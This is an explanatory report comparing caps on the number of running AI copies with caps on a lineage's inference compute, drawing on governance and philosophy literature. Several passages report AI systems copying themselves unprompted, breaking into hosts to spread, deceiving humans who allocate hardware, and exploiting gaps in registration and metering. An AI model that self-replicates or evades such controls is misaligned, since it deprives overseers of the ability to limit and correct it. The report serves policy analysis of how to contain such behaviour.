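# Capping AI Replication by Number of Copies or by Inference Compute

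## Why limit AI replication, and two ways to do it

A cap on AI replication limits how far an AI system may multiply. A *count cap* limits how many copies of the system may run at the same time, and a *compute cap* limits the total computation those copies may use while they run. The two caps are equivalent when the copies are identical and run at the same speed. When copies differ in size or speed, the caps have different effects, and the choice between them depends on what the cap is for.

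### What copying an AI involves

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of an architecture, which is a layout of mathematical operations, and *weights* (or parameters), which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. *Training* sets the weights by feeding the model a vast amount of text and adjusting them little by little until the model predicts the text well. *Inference* is running the finished model, which takes in text as *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one, and produces new tokens one after another. A *running copy*, or instance, is one execution of the model working on its own task, though the exact definition depends on the counting rule. A *lineage* is a model together with its copies and the models that developers derive from it, and both caps assign a single quota to each lineage.

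Almost all the computation needed for the first copy of a model goes into training. For example, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), by the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token. Running the model takes about two FLOP per weight per token, so one copy running at 50 tokens per second would take about 19,000 years to use as much computation as its training did. A second copy needs no further training, only the file of weights and some hardware. At two bytes per weight, the file is 200 gigabytes, which a link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in under three minutes. If the second copy runs on the same machines as the first, the two can often share the file.

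So hardware limits AI replication, but only loosely. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that people can keep building hardware for as long as its output pays for its manufacture. An AI population could then grow exponentially until something else stops it, and population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of a human lifetime. Large fleets of AI agents already exist. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

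### When copying leads to selection

Exact copying changes how many copies there are and nothing else. Evolution by natural selection needs more than that. According to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, perhaps the most commonly cited summary of what it needs comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three conditions:

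1. Individuals differ in form or behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

AI models can meet all three. Developers retrain and modify models, which produces variants. A derived model usually starts from its parent's weights or learns from its parent's outputs. Some variants get far more hardware than others, because customers prefer them or because they rank higher in a developer's tests. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper to Lo and Zhao's, draws the same parallel, treating modified models or agents as offspring and evaluation of candidate models as reproductive success. It adds that, unlike in biology, later models can inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. The blog Cold Takes'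 *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a deliberate version of this process, in which a digital person makes hundreds of copies of itself to try different approaches to a problem, then keeps the most successful one and copies it many times.

The second condition has an exact form. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, defines the fitness of a program as the amount of computing resource that humans allocate to its descendants. He also restates a classical theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher for the case in which offspring are exact copies:

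change in mean fitness per generation = variance of fitness ÷ mean fitness

If every variant spreads at the same rate, the variance is zero and selection does nothing, however many copies there are. If rates differ, small differences compound. Suppose two variants start level and one grows 10% faster per cycle of training and deployment. After one cycle it holds 52.4% of the population. Lo and Zhao put the length of a cycle at three months to a year, which gives 25 to 120 cycles in a human generation. After 25 cycles the faster variant outnumbers the slower about 11 to 1, and after 120 cycles about 93,000 to 1. (Fisher's result fails when descendants differ greatly from their parents. Harris shows that mean fitness need not rise at all if AI systems redesign their successors freely.)

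Some authors worry that whatever makes an AI variant spread will become common, whether or not it is good for people and without anyone intending it. In one of Harris's models, fitness depends partly on real usefulness and partly on deceiving the humans who allocate hardware, so selection favours both. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels gave a broader warning in April 2026. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, AI systems and humanity draw on common resources, so an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert some that people need. It need not be very intelligent to do so; the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. The three researchers want AI reproduction under central human control, which they say must be complete because imperfect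 control selects most strongly for ways of escaping it. The same problem applies to any cap, since imperfect enforcement will let the lineages that can evade it grow fastest.

Researchers disagree about how close this danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into host machines to copy themselves. They grant that this behavior is not yet a product of evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that present systems are thoroughly domesticated, since humans decide which of them get built and run. But he too would ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild.

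### Bostrom and Shulman's case for regulating AI reproduction

The best-known argument for regulating AI reproduction is about politics as much as evolution. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider a future in which humans share the world with digital minds, AI systems that may in some cases have moral or political status. They offer their propositions "very tentatively". Several concern how quickly and cheaply AI systems can reproduce. In their view, this quickly raises some problems that human reproduction raises slowly or not at all.

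One reason to limit AI replication is its effect on voting. If a party or a firm can mass-produce minds that reliably support its cause, a society must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote in its present form. With the hardware in place and one doubling a day, a single mind would become 16.8 million in 24 days, enough to outvote the people of many countries.

The social safety net raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a state pays 10 million citizens a basic income of $10,000 a year, at a cost of $100 billion. If 90 million digital citizens join them and the budget stays fixed, everyone gets $1,000. Human populations could in principle also outgrow a safety net, but only over a very long time. Bostrom and Shulman argue that with digital minds, the state would need rules on reproduction in the short run. They add in an earlier paper that the same growth could push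 wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. More people would then need the basic income while it was shrinking.

The evolutionary argument is the most general of the three. Left alone, they write, evolutionary dynamics would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run." The time frame matters because the variant that spreads fastest this year may be one that nobody, on reflection, would want around in fifty years.

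These arguments do not all support a cap equally well. The first two apply only if a society grants each copy a vote or an income, and it could instead grant these per lineage or not at all. Bostrom and Shulman mention limiting the political power of copies that result from illegal mass replication. The evolutionary argument cannot be avoided this way, because selection goes on whatever a copy's legal status. It also does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Bostrom and Shulman also support regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would go badly, but a cap on quantity is a poor tool for this because it reduces the number of such lives without improving any of them. If digital minds do have interests, there is also a moral objection to limiting their reproduction. Bostrom and Shulman accept that freedom of reproduction would count as a right, but think it needs adapting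 to beings that can copy themselves at will.

### What a cap might be for

Whether a cap works depends on which of these problems it is supposed to solve, because each turns on a different quantity.

Selection among AI systems depends on how unequally variants spread, not on the total number of systems. Even a billion copies would undergo no selection if all their lineages grew at the same rate. If the aim is to slow selection, a cap on each lineage helps to the extent that it stops a successful variant from growing faster than the rest.

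A society may instead want to keep any one lineage from becoming too powerful. Copies of one model tend to have the same goals. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if an AI's goals are "non-indexical", meaning that they don't refer to the particular copy that has them (for example, that malaria should disappear rather than that *I* should prosper), copying it produces agents with identical motives. Ten thousand of these could act as one organisation, with few of the quarrels that hold human organisations back. For this purpose, the relevant quantity is how much the lineage can get done, whether through the number of copies, their speed or the ability of each one.

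Replication can also damage institutions that count heads, such as elections and per-person payments. The number of copies itself causes this harm, because each digital citizen gets one vote and one income, however capable it is. A single very capable one might affect an election in other ways, but it would still have only one vote.

### The two caps defined

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object to discussing the control of AI replication in general terms, because regulators first need a reproducible way to tell which deployments warrant control. A cap likewise needs a measurable quantity.

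Suppose a lineage has n running copies. Copy i spends cᵢ FLOP on each token and handles sᵢ tokens per second, counting both those it reads and those it writes. Its rate of computation is then cᵢ × sᵢ, in FLOP per second. The two caps are:

- Count cap: n ≤ K
- Compute cap: c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ ≤ B

K is a whole number of copies, and B is a rate of computation. A regulator could also cap the total FLOP per month, which would let a lineage run ten times as fast for three days and then stop until the next month.

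c is roughly twice the number of *active parameters*, the weights the model uses for a given token, because each one requires one multiplication and one addition. In many recent models, active parameters are a small share of the total. A model with a trillion weights that uses only 50 billion of them per token has a c of about 10¹¹ FLOP, the same as a model with 50 billion weights that uses them all. This estimate omits the compute needed to relate each token to the text before it, so it is too low for very long documents.

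The earlier model has 100 billion weights, all active, so its c is 2 × 10¹¹. At 50 tokens per second, one copy uses 10¹³ FLOP per second, so a count cap of K = 1,000 and a compute cap of B = 10¹⁶ FLOP per second both allow 1,000 copies. If the speed halves to 25 tokens per second, the compute cap allows 2,000 copies and the count cap still allows 1,000. If the speed instead doubles to 100 tokens per second, the compute cap allows 500 copies and the count cap still allows 1,000, which together do twice as much work as they did at 50.

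Limits similar to both caps have been proposed, and some are in use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) defines "FLOP caps" on the operations an actor may use in a given period, but for AI research rather than inference. The book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a hard limit on the computation that goes into a neural network, as well as a rate limit. Providers of AI services already ration inference by customer. For example, *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute. But such a quota limits each customer's use, not the total use of the lineage that serves them all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes combining aggregate ceilings for a collection of agents with a replication policy and a separate registration for every copy. This literature seems to lack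 a direct comparison of the count cap with the compute cap, or at least one is hard to find.

One reason may be that the choice of unit can hide the difference between the two caps. Lo and Zhao define an AI instance as a fixed quantum of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. If each quantum is q FLOP per second, a limit of K instances is a compute cap with B = K × q. If a law instead counts deployed models one by one, the two caps stay distinct, and the count cap has a *growth loophole*. The operator of a lineage that has reached its limit of K copies can enlarge the model instead of copying it, and may gain much of what the cap was meant to withhold. The count n stays the same while c and the lineage's total compute use rise.

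## Limiting the number of running copies

The count cap n ≤ K is only as definite as the thing that n counts. AI systems offer at least four candidates:

1. Stored weight files: each complete copy of the model's weights on a disk, whether or not anyone runs it.
2. Loaded sets of weights: each complete copy in the working memory of hardware that is ready to run it. A set spread over eight chips counts once.
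3. Conversations or tasks in progress: each separate stream of text that the model is working on.
4. Registered agents: each entry in an official register, whatever hardware and conversations lie behind it.

Only a count of files includes copies that nobody is running, which matters because an operator can start running a stored file within minutes. But the number of files is a poor measure of how much a model is being used. An operator can load a single file onto ten thousand servers, while a careful firm with one server and twenty backups counts as having twenty-one copies. And once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody knows how many files exist.

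The other three candidates all concern running systems, and they can still disagree widely about the same machine.

### One server, 64 conversations

If a server holds one loaded set of weights and serves 64 conversations at once, it is running one copy by a count of loaded sets and 64 by a count of conversations. This arrangement is ordinary; Shiller (2025) notes in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that the clusters of processors behind language models often interweave the computations for many chat responses.

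The reason is that reading weights takes longer than calculating with them. To produce one token, the hardware has to fetch every active weight from memory and perform about two operations with it. The earlier model's 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes. A server that can read 10 terabytes per second takes 20 milliseconds to read them once, so a single conversation gets 50 tokens per second. If the server can perform 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the arithmetic for each token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the processors are idle for most of the 20 milliseconds.

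*Batching* fills that idle time. The server reads each weight once and applies it to the latest token of every conversation in the batch. With 64 conversations, the arithmetic takes about 4 milliseconds, well under the 20 milliseconds it takes to read the weights. Each conversation runs at nearly full speed, and the server's output rises from 50 tokens per second to about 3,200. Without batching, the same work would require 64 such servers.

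Both answers, 1 and 64, correspond to something physical. The conversations share the weights, but each has a memory of its own, the *key-value cache*, where the server stores what the model has computed about the earlier text so that later tokens can draw on it. Its size follows from figures that Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. For every token, the model stores two sets of 128 numbers in each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, which makes about 164,000 numbers, or 0.33 megabytes at two bytes each. A conversation of 10,000 tokens then takes up 3.3 gigabytes, and 64 of them take up 210, more than the 140 gigabytes of the weights themselves. (Caches that large also slow the server down, so the figure of 3,200 tokens per second holds only for short conversations.)

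A cap of K = 1,000 on loaded sets therefore allows 64,000 conversations at this batch size, and more if the operator enlarges the batches. If the cap applies to conversations instead, sixteen servers are enough to reach it.

| What the rule counts | Count for this server | What the operator can increase without raising the count |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weight files | 1, plus any backups | Servers running from the same file |
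| Loaded sets of weights | 1 | Conversations per server |
| Conversations or tasks | 64 | Pieces of work handled within one conversation |
| Registered agents | 1 if a firm has registered one assistant that handles every chat; 64 if each client has registered its own | Conversations per agent |

### What philosophers would count

If language models have anything like minds, philosophers face the related problem of identifying which entity has the mind. Most proposed answers imply a rule for counting such entities.

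On one view, the individual is the model, meaning the architecture and weights in the abstract. Copying it then creates no new individuals, because a thousand identical files specify one model. Only a new variant would add an individual, so a cap on copies would not limit the number of individuals. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he objects that an abstract model need not be running anywhere, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to have a single character.

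On the physical-instance view, an individual is a piece of hardware running the model, which supports counting loaded sets of weights. This view is awkward to apply to batching, because one individual would be holding 64 unrelated conversations, and to the way providers distribute work. In an example that Beckmann and Butlin take from Chalmers, a service processes one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, so three individuals would take part in one chat.

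Beckmann and Butlin prefer the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in a single conversation on whatever hardware, though they also take seriously two newer views based on the persona a model adopts. They base their argument for the virtual instance on the cache: when Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the 101st, it draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, a much richer connection than the written transcript provides. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, the conversation itself, even if different models take it over in turn. Both views support counting conversations, but they give different counts when a service switches from a standard model to a reasoning model halfway through, which makes two virtual instances but only one thread. If the two models belonged to different lineages, a regulator would have to decide whether the conversation counts toward both quotas. *Chuck, Wilson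 and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) supports the thread view, arguing that a character emerges within the conversation and stays the same whether one model or several produce it.

Jonathan Birch, whose position Beckmann and Butlin dispute, thinks that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for any of these individuals to persist. He thinks the only plausible candidates for consciousness are the hardware implementation and the single forward pass, which is the computation that produces one token. Counting forward passes on the example server would give about 3,200 a second. A rule based on that count would measure output and be close to a compute cap.

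None of these views supports counting registered agents, since registration is a legal status that can outlast any particular conversation or machine. Everyday language doesn't settle which unit to count either. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that a user who says a reply sounds like Claude has not picked out a model, an execution or a thread. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) propose four levels of analysis for counting such systems, by analogy with software. Beckmann and Butlin take them to argue that the right level varies with the purpose. If so, a legislature can choose its unit by what it wants to limit, without waiting for philosophers to agree.

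### Registering every copy

In *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Natasha Blycha and colleagues set out the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a legal scheme for counting agents by registration. Each agent has its own entry, linked to an identified person or company responsible for its acts. Existing registers are less detailed. For example, the EU AI Act's database for certain high-risk systems records the system and its provider, not each copy. Blycha and colleagues call an agent created by another agent a *replicant*, whether it is an exact copy or a sub-agent with a different job.

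Replication goes through these steps:

1. An agent's request to create another passes through a software checkpoint, the *legal interlock*, which compares it with the limits in the agent's mandate.
2. If the request is within the limits, the registry creates an entry for the replicant as a child of its creator's entry. The replicant gets a founding record, which the paper likens to a birth certificate, and a mandate of its own, which does the work of an employment contract.
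3. The replicant receives a credential derived from its creator's. The credential can carry the same powers or fewer, but never more.
4. The replicant may now act. When its task is finished, the system decommissions it.

The mandate sets how many replicants an agent may create and how many generations may follow it (the depth of delegation). It also sets their purpose, the models and machines they may run on, how long their credentials last, and whether a human must approve each replicant.

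Limits on number and depth imply a maximum size for the whole family, but it can be surprisingly large. If every agent may create b others, down to a depth of d generations, the family can reach 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ members. That allows 1,111 agents with ten replicants each and three generations, and 88,573 with three replicants each and ten generations. A limit on how many agents may be created is different from a limit on how many may run at once. An agent allowed ten replicants can use up its allowance by creating short-lived ones in sequence, with only one of them running at a time.

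Limits on individual agents are not enough, because spending adds up across copies. In an example credential in the paper, an agent may negotiate for and buy data licences worth up to 50,000 Australian dollars. A replicant's ceiling cannot be higher than that, but ten replicants with the full ceiling could spend 500,000 dollars between them. AULA therefore uses a master mandate to set aggregate ceilings for a *collection*, which is an agent together with all its replicants. Like a compute cap, an aggregate ceiling limits the total across all members while allowing their number to vary.

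The master mandate also limits how often the collection may refer decisions to the human responsible for it, because a growing collection could send more requests than anyone could read. If requests exceed the permitted rate, the interlock narrows what the collection may do or suspends further replication until the person has caught up. The person's capacity to review requests therefore limits replication, and the limit automatically becomes tighter when a collection needs a lot of supervision. An agent also may not approve a request from a replicant that it created.

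AULA depends heavily on other parties for enforcement. A bank or airline that has adopted the scheme checks each agent's credential and refuses any agent without a valid entry. A firm can adopt this rule even if others do not, much as a bank can turn away customers who will not identify themselves. When the responsible person revokes an agent's authority, the credentials of all its registered descendants also become invalid. A counterparty that has not yet heard of the revocation may keep accepting a credential until it expires.

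Refusal does little against an agent that needs nothing from law-abiding firms. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme cannot stop someone from copying a published model onto hardware outside it. They cite a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, although the testers had made breaking in trivially easy. A model that spread this way would have no entry and could not open a bank account, but it could keep running on stolen hardware. Müller and his co-authors warned about this kind of imperfect control.

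AULA would also need changes before it could cap lineages, because it groups agents by the person responsible for them rather than by descent from a common model. If ten thousand firms each ran 100 replicants of the same model, a million copies would be running without any firm exceeding a limit of 100. The proposal also leaves most of the limits to the firms. Legislation sets a minimum registration requirement and each firm adds its own replication policy, so a legislature that wanted a cap would have to choose K itself and add up entries across firms.

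No one yet knows how well any of this would work. Simulations comparing AULA with present controls are under way at a supercomputing facility, but results are not yet available. Blycha and colleagues describe their strongest statements about preventing failures as design claims. Two companies have applied for patents on the architecture.

### What a count makes easy and what it leaves free

People can understand and check a count of copies, which is its main practical advantage. An inspector with a complete register only needs to compare the number of entries with the limit, K, and does not have to know how many weights a model uses or how fast its chips are. The main difficulty is keeping the register complete.

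Registration also helps establish who did what. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or eighteen. Under AULA, they would have eighteen entries, one for the parent and seventeen for its children, and a record of each one's acts would remain after it was gone.

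Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs. "Thin" identity connects an AI's acts to a human, and a register can supply it. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another by their goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. A register of copies does not guarantee thick identity, because eighteen entries may belong to agents that share one goal. They propose a corporation that humans own and AIs run, which would hold property, including computing power, and have an incentive to admit only AIs that share its aims. Counting these corporations would help courts, but it would not limit the number of copies working inside each one.

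Elections and other institutions that deal in whole units can use a count directly. So can a licensing authority, which needs a particular licence holder whose licence it can withdraw. Registration works better for both than counting conversations, because anyone can open another conversation very easily. If each conversation carried a vote, the example server would have 64 votes, and its operator could get more by enlarging the batch.

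A cap on the number of copies is a much weaker limit on what a lineage can do. If copy i uses cᵢsᵢ units of computation per second and runs for tᵢ seconds in a day, the lineage's computation for that day is c₁s₁t₁ + c₂s₂t₂ + … + cₙsₙtₙ. The cap limits the number of terms in this sum but not the size of any term.

Copies that count equally toward a cap can do very different amounts of work. At 50 tokens per second, a copy that runs for one hour a day handles 180,000 tokens, while one that runs all day handles 4.3 million. If the cap is instead 1,000 tasks at a time and each task lasts five minutes, an operator can run 288,000 tasks a day. A rule that counts conversations must specify whether paused ones count. If they don't, an operator can keep a million open, save their caches to disk and run 1,000 at a time in rotation. Counting them means that a customer who leaves a chat open overnight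 uses part of the cap until morning.

Speed and size are just as free, since a faster copy or a larger one still takes up only one place.

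## Limiting the inference compute of a lineage

Unlike a count cap, a compute cap takes into account how large the copies are and how fast and how long they run. The regulator no longer has to define a copy, but does have to specify how to measure computation and over what period.

### A limit per second or per month

The cap B defined earlier limits a lineage to B operations per second at all times, however little it did the day before. A *total cap* limits the number of operations over a period, and the operator chooses when to use them. Suppose B is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, enough for 1,000 copies of the earlier 100-billion-weight model. Over a 30-day month, this adds up to 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. A total cap of that size allows the same 1,000 copies to run all month, but it also allows 30,000 copies for one day or 720,000 for one hour, if the operator can get enough hardware.

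A burst of that size could matter in a cyberattack or in the last hours of an election campaign, when the damage depends on what a lineage can do before anyone responds. For slower harms, such as falling wages, the monthly total is the better measure, and a rate cap wastes capacity. A lineage whose average load is half its peak can use only half of the compute that a rate cap allows over a month, because it cannot save unused compute from quiet hours for busy ones.

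A meter has to add up operations over some interval, so a rate cap and a cap on total compute differ only in the length of that interval. Suppose each calendar month's quota is enough to run 1,000 copies for 30 days. An operator could save April's quota for 30 April and use May's on 1 May, running 30,000 copies on both days. Applying the limit to every stretch of 30 consecutive days would prevent the second day's burst. A regulator could also combine a monthly total with a looser rate cap. A rate cap of three times the average would leave room for busy hours and limit any burst to 3,000 copies.

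### FLOP, tokens and chip-hours

Compute is appealing to regulate partly because it seems easy to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists quantifiability among compute's advantages as a target for regulation, along with the visibility of large data centres and the small number of companies that make the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests examining operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. For a cap on inference, the main candidate units are FLOP, tokens and *chip-hours*, the time a lineage occupies processors, usually converted into hours on a standard chip such as Nvidia's H100. Measurements of the same machine in these units can differ by a factor of more than 100.

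One reason is that the server described earlier spends most of its time fetching weights from memory when it serves a single conversation. In an hour it performs 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP with one conversation and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ with 64. The number of tokens rises in the same proportion, but both cases use one server-hour. A cap on chip-hours therefore encourages operators to batch conversations, unlike a cap on FLOP or tokens.

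Reading and writing differ even more. The server can read a 10,000-token document in less than a second because it processes all the tokens together. Writing 10,000 tokens in a single conversation takes 200 seconds because the server has to generate them one at a time. Both jobs use about the same FLOP, but writing occupies the server 300 times as long.

The effect of a compute cap also depends on the precision of the numbers a model uses. Processors can work with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers allow more operations per second but somewhat reduce output quality. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives peak speeds for Nvidia's B200 chip of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16 bits, 9 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ at 4 bits. A model moved from 16 bits to 4 performs as many operations per token as before but finishes them in about a quarter of the time.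 A FLOP cap therefore allows the same output after the change, while a chip-hour cap allows about four times as much.

Precision also makes the conversion to a standard chip ambiguous. By Shiller's figures, a B200 counts as 2.25 H100s if both run at 16 bits, but as 4.5 if the B200 runs at 4 bits and the H100, which has no 4-bit mode, runs at 8. US export rules multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that runs twice as fast at half the bits gets the same score. Under a cap on FLOP weighted this way, operators could run more operations by lowering precision, as they can under a chip-hour cap. Shiller adds that future AI systems may not use floating-point arithmetic, so a rule should cover operations on any kind of number.

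Idle chips perform no operations and produce no tokens, but they may still use up chip-hours. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts spare machines kept ready, machines that are down and new racks that have not started work as idle. In its example of a company's accounts, these make up 7% of the company's compute. A cap on work done can ignore idle machines, but a cap meant to prevent bursts has to count them, because an operator would use them for a burst.

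Customers are billed by the token, but a token count does not reflect the model's size. A token from Meta's Llama 3 405B takes about 58 times as much computation as one from Llama 2 7B, and a cap on tokens would count both the same. A token cap would therefore have the same growth loophole as a count cap. Multiplying the number of tokens by the FLOP each one requires closes the loophole and turns the token cap into a FLOP cap. But the regulator then needs to know how many active parameters the model has, and Shiller notes that the makers of leading commercial models do not publish such details.

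FLOP is therefore the better legal definition, and chip-hours are a useful check on it. No chip can exceed its peak speed, so an inspector who knows the hours and the type of chip can calculate the most FLOP a lineage could have used. The true figure may be far lower. The example server runs at 0.3% of its peak speed with one conversation and 21% with 64.

### Compute in place of a headcount

A compute cap can be applied without deciding whether a server with 64 conversations holds one individual or 64. Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, writes that a census of digital minds could measure either the number of distinct individuals or the amount of cognitive work done, in basic computations. Counting individuals requires deciding how to treat systems that move between machines or have been cloned or forked. Counting computations does not, because the total is the same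 however it is divided among individuals. The example server performs 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second whether it holds one mind, 64 or none.

The difficulty is that such a number means little by itself. Shiller mostly counts individuals, which he defines by their social or economic roles, but he also gives a way to get from compute to a number of minds:

minds active at once = total FLOP per second × share used for minds ÷ FLOP per second per mind

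In his example, the world's AI chips can perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per second in 2050. Digital minds get 0.1% of that, and each mind needs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so there is enough compute for 20,000 minds.

All three inputs are very uncertain. Shiller's five scenarios for world capacity in 2050 run from 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP per second. The share could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, and he grants that these limits "aren't particularly principled". The compute per mind depends on which system is used as the reference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates the human brain's compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, while Llama 2 7B needs only 1.4 × 10¹² to handle 100 tokens per second. With his moderate scenario for capacity and a share of 0.01% to 0.1%, Shiller gets between 60,000 and 400 million minds in 2030, and between 3 million and 20 billion in 2050. With every input at its extreme, the 2050 range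 widens to between 1,000 and 220 trillion.

A regulator faces less uncertainty than a forecaster, since the cap fixes the total compute and only the compute per mind is unknown. Even so, a cap of B = 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would support 10 minds at once by the human-brain benchmark, about 120 if each resembled Llama 3 405B at 100 tokens per second, and about 7,100 if each resembled Llama 2 7B. If each mind were active for two hours a day, twelve times as many could take turns on the same quota.

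The regulator can enforce the cap without choosing among these figures. The cap alone is enough if the aim is to limit a lineage's power, because power depends more on total work than on the number of workers. In elections, however, a compute cap limits the number of voters only if each voter needs some minimum amount of compute, and an operator who wanted votes would run the smallest model that qualified.

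### Measuring what a lineage uses

Current law provides little basis for limiting inference compute. The EU AI Act's compute threshold, for example, applies to training, and *Beyond Training* finds that such thresholds place no obligation on inference. However, AI providers already meter inference to bill for it and enforce quotas. The same paper rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that fifteen have a technical basis in commercial use. Their readiness depends on the provider cooperating and users having only modest skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

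A user can get around an individual quota by spreading requests over many accounts, but this would not defeat a lineage cap because the provider's total inference compute stays the same. The greater risk is that the provider misreports that total or which model it is running.

Chips could do some of the metering. Aguirre (2025), in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, notes that many phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved operating software, and he describes similar features for AI chips. An authority would license a user to perform a set amount of inference, measured in hours, FLOP or possibly tokens. Once the user had used up that amount, the chip would need new permission to continue. Aguirre pairs this total cap with a limit on how fast a model may run. If each licence were small and expired quickly, the total cap would work much like a rate cap, since an operator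 could not save up licences for a burst. But a chip's meter measures only how much that chip has computed, so to enforce a lineage cap, the authority would have to tie each licence to particular weights. Copies on unmetered devices would still escape the cap.

Dean and Larsen's proposal, published in November 2026, has a more detailed system of accounts. It would work as follows:

1. A company logs every workload in a database. Each entry gives the GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models), the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for inference also give the model and the number of tokens.
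2. Entries for research jobs have pointers to the agent that started the job, and to any workloads and agents that the job started in turn.
3. The company converts the hours into H100-equivalents, sorts the workloads by purpose and estimates how much of its compute was idle.
4. It publishes a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks it.

The accounts are meant to show how much of its compute a company uses to make AI more capable. In the example accounts, that share is 64%, against 19% for serving customers. A lineage cap instead requires the total inference compute used by all the models in a lineage. Pointers to parent agents let an auditor trace which agent started which job, but they don't establish descent, because an agent can start a job that runs an unrelated model. Adding up the entries by model would come closer, but the auditor would still need a list of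 the models in each lineage and would have to combine the logs of every company that runs them. Entries for customers' use identify the customer's account but have no pointer to a parent agent, so they would not show which agents a customer's agent had created.

Dean and Larsen estimate that, with measures beyond their basic method, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They do not consider the basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown. The 6% figure does not come from a trial, and in the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are "not very confident in any given detail". If the same error applied to a lineage's total, an operator with a quota for 1,000 copies could conceal about 60 extra copies. This would matter little for selection, because the lineage would gain 6% in size once and would not grow faster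 afterwards.

Entirely hidden compute is a bigger problem. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides an audit into two tasks: confirming that the company allocates the compute visible to auditors as it says it does, and confirming that no other compute exists. Ruling out hidden compute is harder for a lineage than for a company, because a company's hardware has an owner and a purchase record, while a lineage can run in any data centre that has its weights.

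### Why a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation, so a fixed cap allows more work every year. If the compute needed per unit of work falls by a factor of r each year, the cap allows rᵗ times as much work after t years. When r is 3, it allows 27 times as much after three years.

Measurements suggest that threefold is about right. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running a language model to reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of this came from cheaper hardware and competition between providers, neither of which would loosen a FLOP cap. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers looked only at open models, where they could control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a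 decline of about threefold a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a more precise figure from the same research. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the algorithmic part of the decline was 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. If that rate continued, a fixed cap would allow 33 times as much work after three years, with a range of 3.7 to 308 times across the interval.

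A FLOP cap may loosen more slowly than the estimated 3.22-fold annual gain, because that estimate comes from prices. Larger batches and lower precision make a token cheaper without reducing the number of operations it requires. A chip-hour cap would loosen by the full amount, and by more if the regulator did not convert the hours to a standard chip. Shiller cites an estimate that the speed of AI chips doubles about every two and a half years. Combined with the 3.22-fold gain, that would allow about 77 times as much work under an unconverted chip-hour cap after three years.

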